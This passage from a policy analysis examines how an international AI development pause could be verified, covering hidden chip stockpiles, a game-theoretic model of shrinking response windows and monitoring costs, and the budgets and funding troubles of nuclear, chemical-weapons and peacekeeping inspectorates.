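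Time also works against the cheating state. Staff may talk, and intelligence agencies get more chances to notice something. If a covert project had a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year (again an invented figure), the chance over ten years would be about 65 per cent. In Plan A's scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring make both countries very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Chips also wear out, and a state under effective factory monitoring would struggle to replace hidden ones. But wear is slow compared with progress in methods. If a fifth of the remaining hidden chips failed each year, about a third would be left after five years. If methods improved threefold each year, those chips could then do work that would have needed about 80 times the original stock at the start.

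### Smaller sites and closer inspection

In the worked example, a state would need about 8,000 hidden H100s today to train the dangerous system within a year. With threefold progress each year, it would need about 900 after two years and 100 after four. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. On these figures, the search would go from fairly easy to quite difficult in about four years.

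Checking compliance would also rely on different tools as the years pass. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that a state can use alone from those that require access for inspectors or agreements about hardware. A satellite can detect a huge data centre, but it can't distinguish a room with a hundred AI chips from any other room. Inspectors would have to rely more on records and on visits, which are the part of verification most likely to raise objections about privacy and sovereignty. The organisations affected would also change, from a few large companies to universities and small businesses that had no part in the competition to build frontier AI.

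The MIRI draft would limit this burden by moving small clusters into larger monitored buildings. Owners would still own their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would have fewer declared sites to visit, but governments would still have to check that nobody had withheld chips. The draft also caps special inspections of suspected sites at twenty a year in each country, unless the United States and China agree on another number. Twenty might be enough if a hidden cluster needs a building the size of a warehouse, but would cover very little if one could fit in any office building.

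Better technology could make some inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring devices inside chips may be two to five years away, and that engineers could then fit them to existing chips within another year or two. Inspectors could monitor those chips remotely and visit less often, but the devices would not help with chips that nobody had found.

Inspections would also have to become more intrusive as AI becomes more capable. As long as permitted systems can't do much AI research, inspectors mostly need to know whether a data centre is training a new model. Once those systems can do such research, inspectors also need to know what people are using them for. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive controls and might be impossible. The problem is more serious for Plan A, which deliberately allows systems that can do this research, than for a halt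 that begins before they exist.

If AI methods kept improving for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try, which is a large part of their case for banning research that improves these methods. Alexander places the limit earlier. He argues in *Introducing Plan A* that once university-grade hardware is enough, rivals can no longer make a deal that works without trust, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. Preventing that could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown.

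### Lowering the limits

A fixed FLOP limit becomes more permissive every year, so the parties have to keep lowering it. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could test the capabilities of models trained legally below the limits. It could then propose a lower training limit, a smaller permitted cluster or wider restrictions on research. None of these changes would require a formal amendment. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest that the unmonitored limit might have to fall from sixteen H100s to eight. If efficiency tripled each year, that cut would offset less than eight months of progress.

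No change to the agreement, including an emergency change by the director, can last without the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could weaken the agreement by refusing to update it. Vetoing the end of a halt keeps the restrictions in place, but vetoing a lower limit lets people do more and more under the same limit. The country that vetoes it has broken no rule, and it might have ordinary reasons for refusing, such as complaints from universities that would lose their unmonitored computers.

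The full review conferences, held every three years, would be too infrequent to keep pace with AI progress. Between conferences, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 if it fell threefold each year, and by a factor of more than 200 if it fell sixfold. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to be shorter.

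## How quickly must cheating be found, and how much monitoring is it worth paying for?

Nuclear inspectors base their deadlines on how fast a cheating state could build a bomb. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of material, meaning the time a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon. The 2022 edition of its glossary gives seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for pure compounds of them. The same materials inside used reactor fuel would take one to three months. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months, because the state would have to enrich it further. These estimates assume the state has already built its factories, rehearsed the process and finished the rest of the bomb.

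The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary bases its detection goals on these times. If a state diverts a bomb's worth of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspectors should discover it within a month. They have three months for material in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may allow itself longer in countries where it has concluded that no hidden programme exists. Even the one-month goal is too slow for metal, which a state could convert in ten days, so the goals probably also reflect what inspectors can manage.

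For AI, the equivalent deadline is the response window, the time a state has to discover a breakout and act on it before it is too late to catch up. This window could get shorter every month, whereas the time needed to convert plutonium stays the same throughout a treaty.

In the November preprint *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how quickly the time available to find cheating would shrink during a pause, and how much monitoring two governments would pay for before they gave up on the agreement. The paper combines a simulation of AI progress with a game between two countries. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

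### A six-month lead and a twelve-month window

The simulation has two countries, a leader and a follower. When the pause begins, the leader has just built AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and the follower is six months behind. Without a pause, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the agreement, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research.

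Suppose the follower secretly carries on. It progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start but very little near the end. As the gap closes, the follower has to rely on its own slower research, and it needs twelve months to catch a leader that was six months ahead.

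If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the formula would be:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio, at the moment the leader stops, of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. With u at 3.9 and δ at 13.2 per cent, a six-month lead takes twelve months to close. In the full simulation, research speeds up over time, so δ is lower.

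If the follower breaks out, the response window is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example the leader can restart at once, so the window is twelve months. Gan simply assumes that the window is also twelve months if the leader breaks out.

### The four outcomes

Each country either pauses or advances, and Gan gives it a payoff for each combination:

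| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting while the rival advances) |
| The country advances | 3.2 (unanswered breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

The payoffs come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries expect to share control equally unless one of them breaks out unanswered, in which case it gets everything. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives:

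- cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- unanswered breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would prefer the 2.5 from pausing together.

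Monitoring gives the rival a chance to respond. If the rival discovers the breakout within the window, it can restart its own programme, and both countries then get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the rival would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much?

Gan measures monitoring by how often it would produce evidence if a country were cheating. If that rate is m findings a month, the chance of catching a breakout within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which rises with more monitoring or a longer window.

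A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it doesn't, so on average it gets 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). It gets 2.5 by complying. Cheating stops being worthwhile once 2.2e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5, which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ and uses it to measure how tempting a breakout is. The condition for deterrence is therefore:

m ≥ ξ/w = 0.383/w

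Halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

Neither government will pay more for monitoring than it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which in the example is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Each pays 27 times m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month.

Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months. If the window is initially twelve months, deterrence requires 0.0319 findings a month and costs each country about 0.86. Cooperation still leaves each with about 1.64, comfortably more than a race would.

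### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

During the pause, the two countries' AI stays equally capable, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating after a year has the same gap to close, but its own research runs twice as fast as at the start of the pause. Diffusion is no faster, so the catch-up time falls by less than half.

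| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth. At month 24, each country would be left with 0.699 and would do better to race. Inspectors who tested both countries' AI throughout would have found a constant six-month gap, so a lead in capability is a poor guide to how much time a government has to respond.

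A fixed deadline for detection would fail for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires monitors to discover any breakout within a year, which is just soon enough when the pause begins. The follower starts cheating at month 12, and the monitors discover it ten months later. They have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader 8.61 months after it started cheating.

Gan suggests a detection standard that gets stricter as the pause goes on. With the example's figures, monitors would have to discover a breakout in less than 12 months at the start of the pause, less than 8.6 months after one year, and less than 5.7 months after two. Any time needed to restart would be subtracted from each limit. An AI treaty would therefore need a different deadline for each year, whereas the IAEA has a different one for each material. Negotiators could instead schedule an earlier end to the pause,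 because a follower gains little from a breakout if the leader is due to restart before the follower can catch up.

### What would make the agreement last longer or end sooner?

Gan varies the main example, a proposed 36-month pause, in several ways:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is workable |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
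| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Half the monitoring cost, but two months to restart | 25.4 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The figure of 31.8 is only the point where the game stops applying, because the scheduled restart would then come before a breakout could succeed. With a longer pause and monitoring at half the cost, the same equations would give a limit of about month 36.

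Each extra month that the leader needs to restart shortens the workable agreement by about four months. Compute growth shrinks the window for detecting and responding to cheating by about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause, so a one-month delay uses up as much of the window as four months of compute growth. A government that expected to spend two months debating what to do would lose about eight months of agreement. It could avoid some of that loss by preparing its response in advance.

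The follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader's rate, and monitors checked that it did, the simulated risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game. This raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Cheating then has to be found within 5.44 months, a long enough window to extend the agreement to month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add to monitoring costs, but the agreement would still last longer than before unless those costs rose by more than about 27 per cent.

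### Closer rivals have less time

A follower with more compute of its own relies less on diffusion, so it slows down less as the gap narrows. Gan tests this while keeping the follower six months behind. If diffusion supplies 41 per cent of its progress at the start instead of 81, it catches up in 7.6 months and the agreement works only until month 2.5. If it has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement never works at the baseline cost of monitoring. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin, because the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months.

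If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. How long the agreement works then depends on how big a lead must be before the other country can't recover. If that lead equals the first twelve months of full-speed progress, the agreement works until month 12.4. If it equals the first nine months, the agreement works until month 5.7, and if it equals the first six, the agreement never works.

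How long the agreement works also depends on how the countries expect a race to end. If both expect the leader to end up with 55 per cent of control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, so the agreement works only until month 10.8. If the leader expects 45 per cent, it works until month 25.7. A pause may therefore be easier to keep if the follower believes it has a good chance in an open race, provided the leader's own window stays long.

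### What would a longer pause gain?

In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A mutual pause of 12 months cuts it to 27 per cent, 24 months to 7 per cent, and 36 months to 2.3 per cent. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5 per cent. If these figures were right, a pause of 18.9 months would achieve most of the risk reduction that a longer one could.

The figures assume that both countries comply and that unrestrained development carries a very high risk of catastrophe, 75 per cent, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Safety research reduces that risk quickly in the simulation. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, a 24-month pause would leave a risk of 26 per cent and a 36-month pause about 10 per cent, so the third year would be much more valuable.

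The simulation also assumes that all danger ends when the first country completes its transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. That country might then be able to stop the other from causing a disaster. If it can't, and the second country completes its own transition with weaker safety research, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent, while a race leaves a risk of 99 per cent.

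Better safety research by the follower would help in that case. In Gan's figures for a 12-month pause by the leader alone, the risk is 94 per cent if the follower's danger continues afterwards, but 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader. What the follower does after the pause could therefore matter more than whether the pause lasts one year or two.

### How much depends on the invented numbers?

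Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and changing them has large effects. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the agreement would work only until about month 11. If it were worth 2, cooperation and an unanswered breakout would both be worth 1.6, so the countries would gain nothing by cheating and would need no monitoring. Governments probably do not know which of these values is closer to their own view, and each would have to guess the other's.

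The cost of monitoring is measured in the same invented units. A figure of 27 can't be converted into dollars without knowing what a government would pay to avoid a race, so nobody can tell whether a real inspectorate would cost the baseline amount, half of it or twice as much. The figure also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn.

With the least monitoring that deters a breakout in the model, inspectors would catch only about 32 per cent of breakouts within the window. At the start of the pause, they would take 31 months on average to find one. This level of monitoring would deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

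The IAEA's 2001 glossary uses detection probabilities of 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low") when planning checks on nuclear accounts. Reaching 90 per cent in Gan's example would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires. At the start of the pause, this would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. Even if both countries spent that entire gain on monitoring, they would catch only about 49 per cent of breakouts. Governments that want a high chance of catching a cheat would therefore need much cheaper monitoring than governments that only want to make cheating not worth the risk. The IAEA describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

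Being overtaken may not be decisive either. Gan simulates a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits for the whole period. The follower passes the leader's frozen AI, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes its transition first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to attempt this breakout. It benefits only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example if it could gain a military advantage before the leader recovers.

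The game also covers just one review of the agreement. Countries that expect to renew it many times have more to lose by cheating, which could make it last longer. The game also leaves out false alarms, which could make the agreement break down sooner. The IAEA usually designs its accounting tests to raise a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time, and inspectors have to investigate each one. Even under good conditions, racing remains the best choice for both countries if each expects the other to race.

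The results change again if the game uses the risks from Gan's own simulation instead of the milder 10, 20 and 40 per cent. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart it, so its threat to do so deters nobody. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement works from then until month 10.4. In a version where unrestrained development carries a 25 per cent risk, cooperation is worth less, and the agreement works only until month 0.1.

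Gan therefore treats the dates as results of the chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it holds in every variation that starts with a window, but it depends on compute continuing to grow.

### What would freezing compute change?

If compute stopped growing in Gan's equations, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up no matter when it cheated, so monitoring that worked on the first day would keep working. In reality, algorithmic progress could still shorten that time.

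In the simulation, the follower secretly restarts its normal research programme, which inspectors at declared data centres ought to notice. A covert project would have far fewer chips. If it had 1.5 per cent of the follower's compute, the hidden share assumed in *Introducing Plan A*, and got no new chips, it would take about 33 months to catch up in Gan's equations, however long the pause had lasted. Control over new chips could therefore keep a covert project's catch-up time from shrinking, even if declared data centres kept growing.

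A breakout at declared data centres would be much faster. Forethought's July critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, calculates how fast it could be under Plan A, in which compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

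Forethought therefore warns that finding a violation within a few days may be too slow. The cheating state might also copy its new AI out of the data centres just before its rival destroyed them. Gan's windows are much longer, mainly because the follower starts with little compute of its own and the pause lasts three years instead of a decade. Extra compute also speeds up research less in Gan's model, where a tenfold increase makes it only about three times faster.

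An agreement that lets compute grow would therefore need two time limits for detecting cheating. Inspectors might have years to find a small covert project, but instruments at declared data centres would have to trigger an alert within hours or days. States would also have to decide beforehand how to respond, because a government that deliberated for a week might act too late.

Tom Davidson's proposal to ban new data centres and let software improve instead would keep the response window longer. One drawback is the risk of leaks to covert projects. Another is that large models that reason in readable text may be safer than small models that reason in a form people can't read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but leans towards restricting hardware first because that decision is easier to reverse. If governments later decide they need more compute, they can build it, but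 they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres.

*Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, says that a version of the plan that mainly limits compute would be easier to enforce than the published one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that even a simple slowdown is probably better than none, though not reliably.

### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

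Plan A's main pause, from 2035 to 2040, is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If compute kept quadrupling every year, as Gan assumes, the window for detecting cheating would shrink to just over a month by the end of the pause. Deterring a breakout would then take about ten times as much monitoring as at the start, and governments would pay for that much only if the price of monitoring fell to about a sixth of the baseline.

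But compute in Plan A doesn't grow that fast during the main pause. According to figures that Forethought quotes from the plan's supplement, it grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. Gan's growth rate fits the years just after the deal better than it fits the five-year pause.

At the slower growth rates, a leader and follower like those in Gan's main example could keep a workable agreement for between three and a half and eleven years. Plan A, however, makes the two countries more alike, because they raise the capability ceiling together and their companies publish their methods. If a twelve-month lead is decisive, Gan's formula for equally matched countries gives between 22 months and five years at those same rates. Only the slowest of these rates would let the pause run its full length at the baseline monitoring cost.

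The response window under Plan A could still be much shorter than these dates imply. Gan's example pauses AI when it can automate machine-learning engineering. Plan A's main pause comes when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and in Gan's model the same compute then produces research ten times as fast. A state that broke out of the agreement would therefore have far more capable AI helping it from the first day.

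## What has long-running monitoring cost, and who has paid for it?

Gan's model expresses the cost of monitoring in invented units, but governments have been paying for monitoring for decades. The sums are small compared with military spending. The IAEA, the largest permanent inspectorate, has about €172 million in assured funding for nuclear verification in 2026. Even so, the main inspectorates have trouble collecting what their members owe.

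| Regime | What the money covers | Yearly cost | Set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear verification | Inspections at roughly 1,300 nuclear sites | €172.4m in 2026, plus €51.3m sought from donors | – |
| IAEA work under the Iran deal | Extra checks in one country | About €9.2m (2015 estimate) | – |
| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | 210 industry inspections in 2026, and other work | €82.9m in 2026, including €33.2m for verification | – |
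| Nuclear test ban (CTBTO) | 301 monitoring stations and 325 fixed-term staff | $139.3m in 2026 | $557.6m since 1997, including upgrades |
| START | American costs only | $100m–390m (1990 estimate) | $410m–1,830m |
| CFE | American costs only | $25m–100m (1990 estimate) | $105m–780m |
| Two nuclear testing treaties | American costs only | $50m–100m (1990 estimate) | $85m–200m |
| UN force in Cyprus | About 800 soldiers on a 180 km line | About $55m (mid-2020s) | – |
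| UN force on the Golan | About 1,200 personnel | About $65m–70m (mid-2020s) | – |
| Sinai force | About 1,200 troops | About $70m–80m (mid-2020s) | – |

A dash means that no separate set-up figure exists or that set-up happened too long ago to compare. The figures for the three truce missions and for Iran are rounded.

The first row comes from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The figures for chemical weapons come from a budget decision by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The CTBTO runs a worldwide network of instruments that detect the sound and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions. The treaty it serves, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it needs, including the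 United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it. The CTBTO's members have nevertheless paid for the monitoring for almost thirty years.

The CTBTO's dollar figure is slightly misleading because its budget is partly in euros and counts one euro as one dollar. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the 2026 budget would come to about $149 million.

### Set-up costs and running costs

The most detailed early estimates are in the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), written while START was still being negotiated. It separates one-time American costs from annual ones. The one-time costs include destroying weapons, rearranging bases, checking the other side's first declarations and building facilities for inspectors. The annual costs are for routine inspections, visits to suspected sites and permanent monitoring at factories.

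START accounted for more than half of the total cost of the five agreements the office examined, because it required destroying so much equipment and continuously monitoring important factories. Its estimated annual cost was $100–390 million, or about two and a half times that in today's money. The range is wide because negotiators had not yet settled how many inspections there would be or how much equipment each side would destroy.

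Setting up START would have cost four to five times as much as running it for a year. The ratio is similar for the CTBTO, which has put $557.6 million into installing and upgrading stations since 1997, equal to four years of its current budget, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). A monitoring system that lasts much longer than five years will therefore probably cost more to run than it did to build. If START's annual costs had stayed within the estimated range for all fifteen years of the treaty, they would have made up more than three-quarters of the total cost.

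Monitoring costs may fall after a treaty's first few years. In *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, Allan Krass (1996) writes that governments typically spend most of the money on a treaty between signing it and a few years after it takes effect. He also found that on-site inspection had consistently cost less than predicted. He was writing little more than a year after START took effect, so he could not know what its later inspections would cost. But INF inspectors had been working for more than seven years by then, and his pattern makes sense for treaties that begin by destroying thousands of weapons.

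It makes less sense for the CTBTO, which destroys nothing. Building and upgrading stations has taken only about 18 per cent of the $3.15 billion budgeted since 1997. Many stations are remote, and all need operators, spare parts and a connection to the data centre in Vienna. In 2025 more than 130 needed maintenance or technical help, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The costs of an agreement that relied on instruments in hundreds of buildings would follow a pattern more like the CTBTO's than START's.

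### What the official figures leave out

None of these figures includes much of the cost of satellites. The Congressional Budget Office cited unofficial estimates that one type of American imaging satellite cost about $1.5 billion each and another type $750 million. A single new satellite could therefore have cost about as much as setting up the whole START inspection system. The office didn't expect the treaties to require many more satellites, since the United States was already collecting most of the information for military reasons. Krass writes that officials treated satellites as a "free good" for arms control, and that the intelligence agencies had refused to estimate what share of their spending was for arms control.

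The 1990 study, however, overstates the cost of inspections, because it estimates what the government would have paid a private firm to do all the work, although soldiers and aircraft the government was already paying for could do some of it. This may be one reason why later figures were lower. In January 1991 the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that ran the inspections, expected the two nuclear testing treaties to add $100 million over three years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The Congressional Budget Office's ranges imply at least $235 million if all the set-up costs fell within those three years. The two estimates may not cover the same work, but the agency's is lower, which is consistent with Krass's account.

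The office expected smaller forces under the treaties to save the United States at least $9 billion a year eventually, while compliance and inspections under all five agreements would cost no more than about $0.7 billion a year. The treaties might have cost more than they saved, but only in the first year or two.

### Do costs fall with experience?

INF inspections became less frequent over the years, as planned in the treaty. Governments also learned which monitoring methods were poor value. Krass reports that permanent monitoring at factory gates went out of favour once its cost became clear.

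Better relations did not automatically make inspections cheaper. Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving quickly when the testing treaties took effect, yet a Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States had to use its inspection rights fully because critics might otherwise say it wasn't serious about verification. Inspections had become a way to show resolve, and a government that gave up some of them would have had to explain why.

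Permanent inspectorates have had the opposite experience, because their work grows. The IAEA says it already applies safeguards (checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons) to a record amount of material. It is preparing to inspect a plutonium fuel plant in Japan and underground stores for nuclear waste in Finland and Sweden. Its laboratories and their partners received about 11 per cent more samples in 2022–23 than in the previous two years. It also spends money on staying ready to return to North Korea, where it has had no inspectors since 2009.

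The IAEA's funding has often failed to keep up with its needs. Krass noted in 1996 that money for safeguards had been roughly level since 1984, although the number of sites and the amount of material had risen steadily. Thirty years later, the agency's members have again chosen zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros as the year before, regardless of inflation. By the IAEA's own formula, it needed 3.8 per cent more each year to keep pace. By 2027 its budget will be about 7 per cent below the level it needed.

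So a flat budget doesn't prove that monitoring has become more efficient. The IAEA found €4.4 million in savings for 2026–27, far less than the €51 million its members cut from the proposed budget for those two years.

Monitoring costs more as equipment ages. The CTBTO saved money for years by extending the life of its major equipment and putting off replacing it. Its latest annual report says it is "not viable" to keep operating equipment past its useful life. Since 2023, members have been discussing how to pay for replacements, and the organisation's officials have given them several options with prices.

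Staff also create long-term costs. The IAEA owes its former officials health insurance, and at the end of 2023 this liability was €409 million, almost as much as a year's regular budget. It has set no money aside and pays the bills as they arrive. A temporary inspectorate could avoid this liability by borrowing staff from governments, though borrowed staff might be less independent.

### Three ways to share the bill

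Under INF and START, each country paid for its own inspectors and the host covered local costs such as food, lodging and transport, so the two governments needed no shared fund. If Congress had cut the American inspection budget, the United States would have learned less about Soviet missiles, but Soviet inspectors could have kept working. This arrangement suits two rivals with similar resources that both want to inspect each other's bases.

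Having each state pay its own costs works less well if one of them runs out of money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states had enormous stocks of weapons to destroy and little money to do it. Krass explains that the United States gave them financial help because it had a strong interest in their compliance. The United States therefore paid its own costs under the agreements and part of theirs.

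International bodies mostly rely on assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments set by an agreed scale. Richer states pay more, regardless of how much they have to inspect. The IAEA is charging its members €439 million for all its work in 2026. The OPCW is charging €80 million, and it separately bills states for checks on their own chemical weapons and former weapons factories. Those bills are expected to total only about €248,000, now that the declared stockpiles are gone.

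This arrangement lets a poor country accept inspections without paying for them and gives inspectors some independence from the states they visit. But members have to agree on the total, so the states that most want to save money can hold down everyone else's spending. The CTBTO makes an exception to shared funding for its auxiliary seismic stations, which the host countries are responsible for maintaining.

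In the third method, the governments with most at stake divide the cost. The Sinai force, formally the Multinational Force and Observers, has monitored the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel since 1982. The two countries had expected the UN to do it, but the Security Council would not authorise a force, so they and the United States created one outside the UN, where the Council cannot vote to end it or its funding. Each of the three pays about a third, and several other countries make small donations.

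The UN force in Cyprus combines this method with assessed contributions. The Cypriot government pays about a third of its cost and Greece gives $6.5 million a year, while UN members cover the rest. Turkey pays nothing beyond its ordinary share as a UN member. Paying extra shows that a government values the mission, but it may make the other side suspect that the peacekeepers favour whoever pays them.

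### How the money runs short

Late payment is the most common problem. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had received about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, compared with about 95 per cent a year earlier. Only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full. In a statement on the IAEA's accounts for 2025, the EU said €124.2 million in regular contributions was unpaid, nearly a third of the year's total. It called the increase in arrears unprecedented and warned that the agency could run short of cash.

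The OPCW has 32 members in arrears and spends its reserves while it waits for them to pay. Much of the late money arrives too late to spend on that year's work, so it appears in the accounts as a "cash surplus". The surplus from 2023 was €3.4 million, mostly because of late payments, as is usual. Members let the organisation spend over half of it on computer and building security, which it had been improving since demonstrators broke into its headquarters in 2021.

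Zero-growth budgets limit spending on equipment most, because most of the money goes on staff. Salaries and benefits take 74 per cent of the IAEA's operating budget. For 2026 the agency has €1 million of assured funding for major investments in verification and needs another €11.1 million, which it hopes donors will provide.

Nearly a quarter of what the IAEA wants to spend on verification in 2026 depends on voluntary contributions. Part of the monitoring in Iran under the 2015 deal also relied on donations, even though a major agreement with six powers depended on it. The OPCW is trying to account for chemical weapons left by the Syrian government that fell in 2024. In November 2025, its members decided that donations should remain the main source of funds for this work. They added €438,498 from the 2023 surplus, but stated in the decision that this set no precedent.

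Donations can fix a problem quickly, but the network goes without data until they arrive. In 2025 money from Italy and the European Union restored data from two auxiliary seismic stations in Indonesia, according to the CTBTO (2025). Auxiliary seismic stations, which their host countries fund, delivered about 84 per cent of their expected data in 2024, compared with 88 per cent for the main seismic stations, which the organisation funds centrally. The gap is small, and the hydroacoustic stations did no better than the auxiliary ones, so host funding explains at most part of it.

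The UN's financial troubles are more serious. On 1 December 2025, its members owed $1.586 billion to the regular budget, more than half of it for 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. That is nearly half of the 2026 budget, which abolished 2,900 posts and cut resources by about 15 per cent, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026* (2025).

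Peacekeeping has a separate budget, but the same governments fund it. In October 2025 UN officials said a lack of money would force them to send home about a quarter of the troops and police in nine missions, including those in Cyprus, Lebanon and the Golan. The missions were still needed as much as before. On the Golan, for example, Israeli troops had been inside the buffer zone for ten months.

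### When inspectors had to do less

A mission that depends on donations can run short of money and lose troops, as the UN force in Cyprus did. Voluntary contributions paid for the force from 1964 until 1993 but never covered its cost. Countries that sent soldiers bore much of the expense themselves, and the UN came to owe them around $200 million. Denmark withdrew its battalion at the end of 1992, and Canada followed in 1993 after 29 years on the island. The force shrank by nearly half within about a year.

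The Security Council then put the unpaid part of the bill on the UN's assessed budget, and Cyprus and Greece promised their regular contributions. The truce held throughout, which is some evidence that it depended more on deterrence than on the number of peacekeepers.

A current example is the OPCW's inspections of chemical plants, which check that ordinary industry isn't making weapons. Before the pandemic, the OPCW normally carried out 241 a year, according to India's statement to its conference, *Agenda Item 13* (2025). The number fell during the pandemic, and members approved only 210 for 2026, with a return to 241 in 2027.

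Money does not fully explain the lower number. India argued in an earlier statement, *Agenda 10(e)*, that the organisation could afford 241 inspections without a larger budget. The OPCW's figures give this some support. Its verification budget rises by only about €963,000 between 2026 and 2027, when the 31 inspections return. Even if the inspections account for the entire increase, they cost around €31,000 each and, in total, little more than 1 per cent of the organisation's budget.

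Most of an inspectorate's costs are therefore fixed. It needs trained staff, laboratories, secure computers and a headquarters whether it makes 210 visits or 241. Cutting visits is easy at short notice, but it saves little and loses some of the evidence that the rest of the budget is spent to collect.

### Has any regime ended because it was too expensive?

None of the arms control agreements covered earlier ended mainly because of the cost of monitoring. The United States left several of them for strategic or political reasons. Restoring any of those agreements would have cost far less than the weapons each side later bought or planned.

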